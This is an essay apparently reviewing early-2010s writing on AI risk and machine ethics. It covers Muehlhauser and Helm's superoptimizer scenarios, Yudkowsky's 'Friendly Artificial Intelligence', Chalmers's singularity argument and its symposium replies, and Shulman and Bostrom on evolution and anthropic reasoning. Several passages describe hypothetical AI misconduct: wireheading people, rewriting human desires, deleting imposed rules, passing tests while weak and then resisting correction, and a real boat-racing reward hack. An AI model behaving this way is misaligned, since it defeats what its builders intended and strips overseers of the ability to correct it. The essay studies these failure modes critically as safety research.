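This works well while the machine is weak. It can raise *S* by treating painful illnesses, improving the food, or introducing people who are likely to get on. The builders see happier people and conclude that they chose the right goal.

Then the machine learns to alter brains with drugs, surgery or nanotechnology. It no longer has to give anyone a pleasant life, because it can apply the maximum gloss to any experience. Once *g* is at its maximum, music and friendship can't raise it further, but they still take resources to provide. Lying still on the ground takes far fewer, so everyone lies on the ground in bliss. People might object beforehand, but *S* includes neither their objections nor their consent. The machine even has a reason to stop them from interfering, since interference would lower the total.

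The builders might have defined pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in a brain or a computer. In that case the machine doesn't need people at all. If it controls resources *R*, and each mind costs *c* to run with its signal at the maximum *g*, the best total it can reach at any moment is

*S = (R ÷ c) × g*

Halving *c* doubles the score, so the machine looks for the smallest mind that still meets the definition. A human mind takes a lot of resources, so the machine eventually covers its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds instead, each with its reward signal at maximum.

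The machine works correctly in both versions, and the builders get as much as possible of what they wrote down. But *S* omits almost everything else people care about, and the machine will sacrifice any amount of it for a slightly higher score.

A committed hedonist could reply that this is a wonderful outcome. Muehlhauser and Helm's argument relies on readers disliking the outcome, so it would not persuade someone who doesn't. Most people do dislike it, which is enough to make the goal a bad choice. The argument was purely hypothetical in 2012, but a mild version of the failure has since occurred. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

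### Some attempted repairs

Muehlhauser and Helm went through several other goals and safeguards, with similar results.

| Goal or safeguard | What a superoptimizer might do |
|---|---|
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground |
| Obey rules that sit outside its goals | Delete the rules, or build another machine without them |
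| Treat "do not harm humans" as a goal | Exploit whatever definition of "harm" the builders chose |
| Learn ethics from examples | Generalise from the wrong features of the examples |

A machine designed to satisfy as many human desires as possible has a good reason to change those desires. One person's preferences are often inconsistent, and no possible world can satisfy inconsistent preferences. Different people's preferences also conflict. If two neighbours each want to be the richer one, the machine can't satisfy both, but it can make both stop caring.

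One chapter quoted a well-known story about the US Army to show what can go wrong with learning from examples. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise tanks among trees, and it did well until they tested it on new photographs. It had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the weather had differed between the two original sets. Yudkowsky's chapter used the same story but admitted in a footnote that it may be apocryphal, since he couldn't find a first-hand report. The tanks stood in sunshine in one chapter's version and under cloud in the other's. The story is probably folklore, given that its details change, but the lesson holds because neural networks do make mistakes of this kind.

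Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that the design of a machine's goals "must be explicit to be safe". They had found real dangers in learned goals, but they had also just shown how badly explicit ones can fail. Since then, AI developers have mostly trained their systems on examples and human judgements instead, because nobody managed to write the goals down.

They admitted that they hadn't shown every moral theory to be unsafe. They listed thirteen other theories, from rule utilitarianism to Kantian ethics, and invited readers to test them. They discussed Kantian machines only in a footnote.

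### Do people know what they want?

The thought experiments depend on intuition, so Muehlhauser and Helm looked for firmer evidence in psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, people saw two photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give some of them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Few noticed the switch, and the rest gladly explained their choice. Some praised the woman's smile, although the woman they had chosen wasn't smiling. A patient whose brain hemispheres were disconnected did something similar. When researchers showed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere alone, he got up and left, then explained that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

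The evidence about moral judgement is weaker. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that the smell of fresh bread, a stink too faint to detect and a feeling of cleanliness all significantly affect people's moral judgements. But one of the three studies they cited was, according to its title, about task performance and helping, not moral judgement. The evidence on disgust also weakened in 2015, when the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available experiments and found a small average effect, which vanished when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

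Muehlhauser and Helm also drew on neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. Neuroscientists had found neurons in primates whose firing rates track the expected value of each available action. Reading human values from the brain may still be difficult, because at least two systems produce them. The "model-free" system repeats actions that brought a reward before, while the "model-based" system selects actions for their predicted results. The value we place on a thing also depends on where we are looking and whether we think we own it. They concluded that human values are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify".

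This evidence best supports the last part of that conclusion, because if people can't report their own motives accurately, builders can't get a specification by asking them. It shows less clearly that the values themselves are complex. A complicated mechanism can do something simple, as a pocket calculator's circuit does when it adds, and someone with simple tastes in faces could still be wrong about what they are. The variety of things people care about in daily life is probably better evidence of complexity than the brain scans.

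### Ideal preferences

If present desires are such a poor guide, perhaps the machine should aim at what we would want if we knew more and had more of the desires we wish to have. Muehlhauser and Helm introduced this idea with examples of people who wish their desires were different. Mary wants cake but would rather not want it. After a brain injury, Ryan no longer desires his wife but wishes he did.

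Coherent extrapolated volition belongs to a family of views that philosophers call ideal preference or full information theories of value. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton defended versions of them in the 1970s and 1980s. Muehlhauser and Helm saw several advantages in using this approach for a superoptimizer. It would leave room for moral progress instead of fixing the values of one moment, and reflection might remove contradictions and make human values simpler. Reflection might also bring people's values closer together. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both then learn that neither exists. A religious reader would notice that the example assumes this conclusion.

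Ideal preference theories also face some standard objections, which take up a large part of the literature.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the way these theories require. To compare two lives fairly, you have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it's like to live in a traditional Amish community is not knowing the alternatives, and someone who has already tried the alternatives can't experience that. Making the person forget each life before trying the next only postpones the problem, because she must eventually remember them all together to judge them.

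Sobel also asked why we should trust such a person's advice. Someone with perfect knowledge might see our limited lives roughly as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead. Railton's version relies on what the informed person would want for her actual, uninformed self. That removes some odd results, such as a desire for things that only a perfectly informed person could enjoy, but the informed person might still conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

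The answer may also not be unique. A person who learned the same facts in a different order might end up with different desires, and two fully informed people might still disagree. Finally, David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should idealise at all. We trust a watch more under good conditions because it then tracks the correct time. If there is no independent truth about value for our desires to track, it's hard to explain why the idealised desires are better.

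Muehlhauser and Helm had a partial answer to Enoch, though they didn't mention him. On their account, we idealise because we wish our desires were different. But those wishes are also products of the biases they had just described, so it isn't clear why we should treat them as decisive. They asked whether people's values would converge, whose values the machine should extrapolate, and whether a unique result exists, but left these questions to future researchers. They also cited Sobel's 1994 paper, but only in a list of works on this family of theories, so a newcomer would not guess that it attacks those theories.

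These objections matter more for a machine than for a theory in a book, because a superoptimizer would act permanently on one idealisation while philosophers were still arguing about which is right. Muehlhauser and Helm never applied the test they had set for other theories to the one they favoured. Suppose the machine's score depends on satisfying our extrapolated desires, and it has some freedom over how to extrapolate them. It could then raise its score by choosing the lessons, and the order of lessons, that leave us with desires it can easily satisfy. This is the rewiring problem again, now in the extrapolation itself. The builders could avoid it by fixing the method of extrapolation separately from the score, but then they would have to specify the method exactly, and they couldn't correct it later.

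Muehlhauser and Helm's most concrete suggestion was about inferring what people want from inconsistent behaviour. Computer scientists had already written programs that treat a person's inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true set of preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm proposed that many of these deviations come from the model-free system, and that researchers might use neuroscience to predict and remove them.

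A man who wants to stop smoking may still light a cigarette out of habit twenty times a day. Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but a habit pushes the same way every time. If a program treats his lapses as random errors, more data will only strengthen its conclusion that he wants to smoke. Separating habits from plans is a good idea, but the hard part is deciding that the man's plans represent him better than his habits do, and brain data can't settle that.

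Muehlhauser and Helm were too hopeful about combining different people's preferences. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. In a footnote, they suggested that the theorem is a less serious problem because brains encode how strong a preference is as well as its rank. But the economist Amartya Sen had shown in 1970 that knowing the strength of preferences doesn't help unless you can also compare it between people, and there is no obvious common scale for firing rates in different brains.

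Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers for feedback in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*. One reader felt "a strange sense of calm" on finding that the institute finally had people who could write such articles, and thought it now had a realistic chance of interesting mainstream academics. Another complained that the draft spent a long time on the problem and very little on what a solution would look like.

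Muehlhauser and Helm made most of the same points about machines that follow instructions literally as the institute's older web essays, but they cited well over a hundred works against which an academic could check them. To show that people outside the institute shared the worry, they quoted a 1984 warning by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the more freedom we give our servants to choose the means, the more we expose ourselves to accidents.

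### Why human minds mislead us

Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" is about how people come to be confident about machines they don't understand. He described an experiment in which people said they believed God could be in many places at once, but retold stories about God as if he could attend to only one thing at a time. They did the same, less strongly, with an imaginary computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth. He also warned against the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is to conclude that the future will be full of cheesecakes the size of cities because a superintelligence could build them. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the machine would also need a motive to build them.

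The chapter separates two ways of failing. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong goal, so the machine would do harm even if it worked as they intended. Yudkowsky's example is a machine programmed to implement communism, with no way to find out that communism doesn't make people happy. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what its builders think it does. Bill Hibbard, who later became one of the institute's research associates, had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and should value it. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank story didn't apply to this kind of learning in general, and he had already replaced the proposal with another.

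Yudkowsky's main worry was that tests would not reveal a technical failure in time. While a machine built to produce smiles is weaker than its programmers, it may be able to produce them only by making people happy. It then passes every test, and the fault appears only when the machine is strong enough to produce smiles in other ways and to resist correction. This argument doesn't depend on the details of Hibbard's proposal, and it is better than anything Muehlhauser and Helm say about testing.

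Much of the text, including the opening lines and both examples of failure, had already appeared in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, so an academic who knew his earlier work would have found little new. This may be why Muehlhauser left the paper off his lists of forthcoming papers.

Yampolskiy and Fox covered similar ground in "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model", but with formal definitions. They adopted a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg, which in its usual form is

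*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)*

Here *π* is the agent, *V* is its expected total reward in an environment *μ*, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum runs over all computable environments. Nothing in the formula refers to a body, emotions or a conscience, so an agent could score very highly without any of them. Yampolskiy and Fox also pointed out that markets and natural selection can find solutions that no human planner could, although neither has a mind.

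Yampolskiy and Fox argued that much of human decency depends on people having roughly equal power. We co-operate partly because other people can help us or punish us, and a machine far stronger than us would have no such reason. This is a sound argument against expecting kindness by default. Their claim that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds is less useful, because engineers don't pick designs from that space at random. People will build the first such machines for human purposes, which they accepted might give the machines some human properties, and we can't work out how many from the number of possible designs.

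Bostrom and Yudkowsky's "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", for the Cambridge handbook, was the most accessible of the four to outsiders. They began with a bank that finds its program for assessing mortgage applications is approving fewer black applicants, even though the program isn't given applicants' race. If the program is a neural network, the bank may be unable to find out why. They then discussed machines with more general abilities, whose builders can't check each action in advance, just as Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves. They also discussed whether machines could have moral status, and argued that a mind's status shouldn't depend on whether it runs on neurons or silicon if its functions and experience are the same.

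"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence," by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, made a better case than Muehlhauser and Helm did for allowing for moral progress in a machine's values. Its example is a long-lasting machine built by Archimedes with the moral code of ancient Greece permanently fixed in it. We would be horrified by the result, and our descendants might feel the same about a machine with our moral code.

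### The printed replies

The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú, of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, replied to Muehlhauser and Helm in Eden and colleagues' book. He accepted the term "superoptimizer" but little else, complaining that there was "not a single concept, line or idea related to ethics" that he could accept. In his view, ethics has no universal foundations because each community builds its own code on prejudice and opinion, so nobody could discover the "true values" to put into a machine. He also thought Muehlhauser and Helm had ignored the body. He argued that creatures feel and act according to their physical structure, so machines with different bodies and minds would have their own ethics.

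Vallverdú's first objection only partly applies. Muehlhauser and Helm had declined to take sides on the foundations of ethics, and their proposal starts from what people want, not from moral truths. But if communities differ as deeply as Vallverdú believed, their extrapolated values may never converge, and Muehlhauser and Helm had no answer to that. His point about bodies supports their case more than it weakens it. If a superoptimizer would have an alien ethics of its own, that is a reason to worry about building one, and he didn't suggest what anyone should do about it.

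Colin Allen, who had written *Moral Machines* (2009), one of the main books on machine ethics, with Wendell Wallach, replied to Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky's two kinds of failure were sound as rules of thumb but about as practical as telling an investor to "buy low, sell high". He had first heard the tank story more than 25 years earlier, and Yudkowsky had cited nothing more recent than 2004. Researchers had since published specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems, and Allen wanted to know whether any of them were on the right track. He also objected to the jump from a machine in development to a superhuman one, arguing that the dangers might be quite different if superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars rather than from military robots.

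Allen's complaint about the literature is fair, because Yudkowsky had reused text from 2005 without updating it. Allen was less fair about the content. He read Yudkowsky as saying that we should be neither terrified of superhuman AI nor naive about building it, but Yudkowsky had written that mistakenly believing a machine to be friendly was an obvious path to global catastrophe. Allen also mentioned the problem of machines that pass their tests and then fail in new conditions, but didn't say how he would solve it.

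Allen also wrote a reply with Wallach to Omohundro's chapter about the chess robot. They agreed that we need careful design "if we are to have machines we can live with", but doubted that the danger would take the form Omohundro described. They accused him of Yudkowsky's Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, which is to assume that a machine will do something just because it can. That charge is wrong, because Omohundro's robot had a motive, which was to win at chess. Their better objection was that the chapter gave no evidence from real organisms or real machines.

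Specialists in machine ethics recognised part of the problem. They had long accepted that builders must make moral principles precise, and Muehlhauser and Helm could quote several of them saying so. James Moor, one of the book's editors, had written that more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics. But Allen did not accept that superhuman machines deserved attention before anyone could describe how engineers would build them. It probably didn't help that he was answering the institute's oldest text, while Vallverdú answered the chapter that discussed Allen's field and cited his work.

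The institute's side was not always receptive to machine ethics either. In their other 2012 paper, for the journal *Topoi*, Yampolskiy and Fox called it misguided to attribute moral agency and rights to all intelligent machines and proposed safety engineering instead, according to the abstract in *Three new papers on AI risk*. In the following years, most machine ethicists kept working on the decisions of present-day systems, while a largely separate group worked on superintelligence.

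## How did philosophers take up the singularity?

David Chalmers, who had made his name with work on consciousness, was the best-known philosopher to write about the intelligence explosion in these years. He never worked for the institute, but in the first footnote of *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) says that an invitation to speak at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit in New York spurred him to think further about the subject. He also thanks six people for comments on the paper, including Vassar and Shulman.

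Chalmers had been thinking about the idea since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory, and had defended it on Australian television in 1996, as he recalls in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He first came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. The Summit therefore gave an already sympathetic philosopher an occasion to write, and the institute achieved this without any peer-reviewed paper of its own.

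Chalmers was surprised that academics had mostly ignored the subject. I. J. Good was an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his 1965 article at the time, and later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops. Chalmers guessed that the "highly speculative flavour" of the idea had put academics off. In 2011 Muehlhauser gave a different explanation, that the institute had failed to write in the academic style. Chalmers was willing to cite work that lacked that style, and referred readers to the unreviewed *Creating Friendly AI* for a much deeper treatment of how to constrain a machine's values.

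### The argument in numbered premises

Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected the singularity to say exactly which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In a slightly shortened form, Chalmers argued:

1. Barring defeaters, AI will exist before long.
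2. Barring defeaters, if AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Barring defeaters, if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These timescales were more cautious than those of Good, who had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, or Yudkowsky, who in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021 and later withdrew the estimate. Chalmers thought human-level AI before 2100 was more likely than not, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

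A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, because people or machines may not want to build a successor, or may prevent others from doing so. A simple lack of ability doesn't count, because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would conclude only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it. Anyone who expects machines to reach a limit in ability therefore has to reject one of the premises.

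Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind. He had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, who doubted that their government would ban such machines. They thought a ban would only make another country more likely to build them first.

He gave two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

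Chalmers relied on what he called extendible methods for premise 2. These are methods that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning probably qualify. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because improving the emulation past a certain point only gives a more faithful copy of the same brain. Chalmers expected emulated brains to help researchers find another method that is extendible.

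Premise 3 restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and whoever built it. If each machine can build another that is more intelligent by at least δ, a long enough series of machines will reach any level of intelligence. The induction depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

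The thesis might be false. Chalmers gave the example of a 10% improvement that allows only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to no more than about 21%, however many generations there are. He thought larger returns were more plausible, because a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person had made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. But this example covers one step by one man who had able predecessors, and it doesn't show what happens after fifty steps. Chalmers stated the assumption more exactly than the institute's own review chapter did, but he had little more evidence for it.

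Chalmers also showed that the argument works even if intelligence isn't a single thing. It requires some ability *G*, such as programming, that makes its possessors better at building systems with more of *G*, and some other ability *H* that people care about and that rises when *G* rises enough. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, *G* explodes and *H* rises too. On this version, an explosion in one ability might leave others behind. Skill in science may well rise with skill in programming, but he was less sure that the capacity to be happy would.

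### A symposium in two issues

The symposium on Chalmers's article began at a party after the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona, where Chalmers had given a talk on the singularity. In *Introduction*, Uziel Awret (2012) recalls agreeing with Chalmers at the party that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret became the issue's guest editor and invited commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science-fiction writers and others. The journal also accepted submissions.

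They received enough commentaries for two issues, both dated 2012. The contents page from the publisher, Imprint Academic, lists 13 in the first. The other 13 appeared in the second, including Shulman and Bostrom's, which Awret's introduction had placed in the first. Ned Block and Paul Churchland, two prominent philosophers of mind, had agreed to contribute, but neither appears in the final list.

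The 26 papers had 28 authors. Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among them, with the rest coming from fields such as physics, neuroscience and psychiatry. He sorted the papers by their main subject:

| Main subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Whether AI or a singularity will happen | 12 |
| How to make a singularity go well | 3 |
| What a singularity would be like | 3 |
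| Consciousness | 3 |
| Personal identity | 3 |
| Links to science fiction and theology | 2 |

By his count, which left out one paper on consciousness, four papers endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven more were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were thoroughly sceptical. This split of 15 friendly papers to 10 sceptical ones is not a reliable measure of academic opinion, because Awret chose many of the authors, and people who think a subject is not worth taking seriously seldom volunteer to write about it. Four of the friendly papers came from people with links to the institute: Shulman and Bostrom, Goertzel, Yampolskiy, and Kurzweil, who had helped to start the Summit. Without those papers, the two sides are nearly equal. At least seven of the authors also contributed to Eden and colleagues' Springer volume or helped to edit it, so the two projects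 drew partly on the same small group.

Of the ten sceptical papers, Chalmers thought that three dealt with his arguments in detail and three did so at least a little. The other four expressed doubts without really addressing his premises. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who wrote one of those four, stressed that human intelligence involves understanding. Chalmers replied that his argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. He gave a similar answer to people who stressed the body or culture, saying that engineers could give a machine a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems.

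Hanson made the unusual objection that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and culture was also developing, so he expected humanity to reach AI++ levels of intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, which is perhaps AI+ but far less than the gap between a person and a mouse. He saw no reason to expect culture to make up the difference in that time.

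Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and so can never reach AI++. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so intelligence could increase a great deal within it.

Some of the papers on other subjects had little to do with the argument. Shanahan (2012), in "Satori before Singularity", discussed how inscrutable a superhuman mind might be to us. Chalmers noted that Shanahan's superintelligent beings seemed to share Shanahan's own sympathy for Wittgenstein and Buddhism. Chalmers was inclined towards dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical world, and he suggested that by the same reasoning the beings would certainly be dualists.

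Chalmers's main complaint was that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, although he thought the success of his argument might depend on it. Drew McDermott and the engineer Igor Aleksander did touch on diminishing returns. The hardest test Chalmers reported came from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, who applied Good's reasoning to education. If we could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, that person could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this, so a believer in the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different. Chalmers suggested that pupils' brains might limit what teaching can achieve, while designers of machines can change the brain as well.

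The philosopher David Thorstad later argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis relies on growth assumptions that lack enough support, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the case for scepticism.

### Dennett, Prinz and Hutter

Daniel Dennett was probably the most famous contributor, but most of his paper was not about the singularity. In *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), he praised the clarity of Chalmers's article and then called it "a mystery story of sorts" whose solution comes only at the end. Chalmers took him to mean that the article was really about consciousness, and said this was a misreading.

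Chalmers and Dennett disagreed about what follows from a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness faded during the process, she would go on sincerely reporting vivid experiences that she no longer had. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that a machine with the right organisation would be conscious. But he also believes that no description of what a brain does can fully explain why there is any experience. Dennett thought the experiment should have led him to give up this belief. Chalmers replied that it shows only that chips would leave as much unexplained as neurons do.

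Chalmers is right about the logic, but I. J. Good's argument is unaffected either way, and the exchange contributed little to the symposium's subject. Chalmers had already proposed measuring intelligence by behaviour, so AI++ would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Dennett's one concrete objection to the singularity was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that even such a measure would capture something people care about. Dennett ended his paper with seven psychological explanations for Chalmers's views, including faith and fame, and Chalmers called them "hopeless".

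Dennett also thought that people should worry about their dependence on the internet instead, while McDermott ranked environmental catastrophe as the greatest worry and nuclear war as the second. Chalmers replied that a subject can be important even if another one is more important. He thought that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave millions to think about the environment.

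In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz accepted the reasoning for a singularity for the sake of argument and tried to show that it led to an absurd conclusion. He complained that the argument "proves both too much and too little". He borrowed Bostrom's idea that advanced civilisations could run huge numbers of simulated worlds, so that most minds like ours would be simulated. If a singularity is likely, Prinz argued, it has probably happened already and we are living in one of its simulations. Our creators would then probably shut us down before we could build anything that threatened them.

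Chalmers had some sympathy for the premise about simulations. But he expected superintelligent beings to run millions of them at once without watching, much as scientists leave a program running overnight, and an unwatched simulation would pose little danger to them. Nobody can know much about the habits of such beings, so neither side has good evidence. Prinz added that people might destroy themselves by more ordinary means, such as disease or weapons. Chalmers replied that he was content with his conclusion that there will be a singularity if nothing prevents it. That is fair, but it shows how much the clause about defeaters weakens the conclusion, which would be true even if Prinz were right that we are all doomed.

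Marcus Hutter thought a singularity was likely and considered what it would look like. In his scenario, superintelligent systems interact in a virtual world that runs faster and faster. If everything in that world speeds up together, its inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down drastically. People outside might miss the event too, because information that a machine has compressed as far as possible looks like random noise. Chalmers expected both groups to notice more. He thought people outside would either interact with the systems at least briefly or die suddenly. The inhabitants could compare themselves with processes that presumably would not speed up, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast.

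Hutter also found it hard to separate greater speed from greater intelligence. Chalmers partly agreed, and imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thought most people would call it superintelligent, even if its algorithms were no better than ours.

### McDermott and the wrong draft

McDermott, of Yale University, made the most technical criticism. He had commented on Chalmers's article before publication. He argued that endless improvements can add up to a limited total. Chalmers replied that he had excluded such a series by definition, since each machine had to exceed its predecessor by at least δ. This is correct, but McDermott could still say that real machines will fail to improve by δ at some point, and Chalmers agreed that the premise was open to question.

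McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed extendible methods only for premise 2, the step from AI to AI+, for which a small improvement is enough. He expected the machines to invent new methods later.

The more ambitious objection came from the theory of computation. In a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), McDermott concluded that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Suppose a driver has to visit a list of towns and wants a route shorter than 500 miles. It is easy to check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but nobody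 knows a fast way to find one in every case. This problem is among the hardest in NP, which computer scientists call NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

If that is so, better machines may gain little on these problems. Suppose the best method takes 2ⁿ steps for n towns. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more towns in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. McDermott built this difficulty into his definition of an extendible method. At each round of improvement, the new program had to solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems in an NP-complete class of a size that grew with each round. If P and NP are different, no series of programs can keep doing this.

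Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote a paragraph in reply for their Springer chapter. Muehlhauser posted it on LessWrong in *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers?*, a thread where a member had offered to put readers' questions to Chalmers. He and Salamon agreed that P and NP are probably different but denied that this makes an intelligence explosion any less plausible. An explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, who can't solve every NP-complete problem quickly either. A delivery company can use a good route when it can't find the best one, and a machine could likewise become far better than people at science or strategy without finding the best solution to every problem.

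Muehlhauser also warned readers that the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's response because of a miscommunication between McDermott and the editors, and he linked to a corrected version on McDermott's page at Yale. He then reported that he had sent McDermott the rebuttal, "and he said he agreed with our rebuttal". One reader was surprised enough to ask whether he meant Chalmers, but he meant McDermott.

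Muehlhauser is the only source for McDermott's concession, which covers a single paragraph. Another reader pointed out that McDermott had also complained that Chalmers never showed existing methods to be extendible enough. Muehlhauser agreed that the paragraph didn't answer this, but said that Chalmers's forthcoming reply did. Still, an expert had published a technical objection, two people at the institute had found the flaw in it, and the expert had apparently agreed. Muehlhauser had hoped for exchanges like this when he first argued for writing in journals, though Chalmers's article prompted this one.

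### What evolution can tell us about AI

The institute's own contribution was *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), which Shulman wrote with Bostrom. They examined Chalmers's argument from evolution, which the roboticist Hans Moravec had also used. They thanked Chalmers for comments on the paper, as Chalmers had thanked Shulman two years earlier.

They separated two versions of the argument. In one, engineers reach AI by rerunning evolution on computers. In the other, evolution's success shows that intelligence can't be an extremely hard problem, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. Both versions assume that it wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce human intelligence.

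To see whether engineers could rerun evolution, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many neurons they would have to simulate. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, insects have 10²⁴ in total, and including all other animals raises this to about 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the detail of the simulation. The most powerful supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. Computing power had been growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would multiply it by about 10¹⁵, just enough to reach the bottom of the range. The inputs they list seem to give 10³⁴ for the bottom, not 10³¹, in which case a century would not be enough.

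An engineer could avoid much of this computation by leaving out things like immune systems and lethal mutations, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would reduce it by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. They doubted that this version of the argument could succeed, so most of the paper concerns the assumption behind both versions.

The obvious evidence for that assumption is that evolution did produce us, but this evidence is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers get observed. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the people who exist will look back and see that evolution succeeded on their planet. Similarly, a survey of only lottery winners would suggest that every ticket wins.

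### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how we should reason from the fact that we exist, and how much we can infer from that fact depends on the answer. Shulman and Bostrom used an example to compare the two main rules. In it, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You wake up in one of the rooms, and then discover that its number is 10 or lower.

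Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers, in this case everyone God created. Before you see the number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone has a low number after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails, so once you see the number,

*P(heads) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/100) = 100/101*

or about 99%.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour possibilities with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so you initially consider it a hundred times as likely. But the low room number is a hundred times as likely after heads, so the two factors cancel and you give heads and tails a 50% chance each.

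If the reference class for SSA contains only evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, however hard that was, so our existence is no evidence of whether it was hard or easy. Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that evolving intelligence is fairly easy, since there would then be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, that would only reduce the factor to about 10⁹⁷⁶. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that a follower of SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the easy hypothesis is true.

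Few people would feel comfortable making that bet without any fossil evidence. SIA also has the strange implication that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain that you live in one. A commenter on *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the LessWrong post that presented the paper as a sample of the institute's recent work, blamed this on careless use of infinity and not on the rule. That may be right, but anyone using SIA would still be answering a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. SSA has a different weakness, because its answers depend on the choice of reference class and there is no agreed way to choose one.

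### Octopuses and crows

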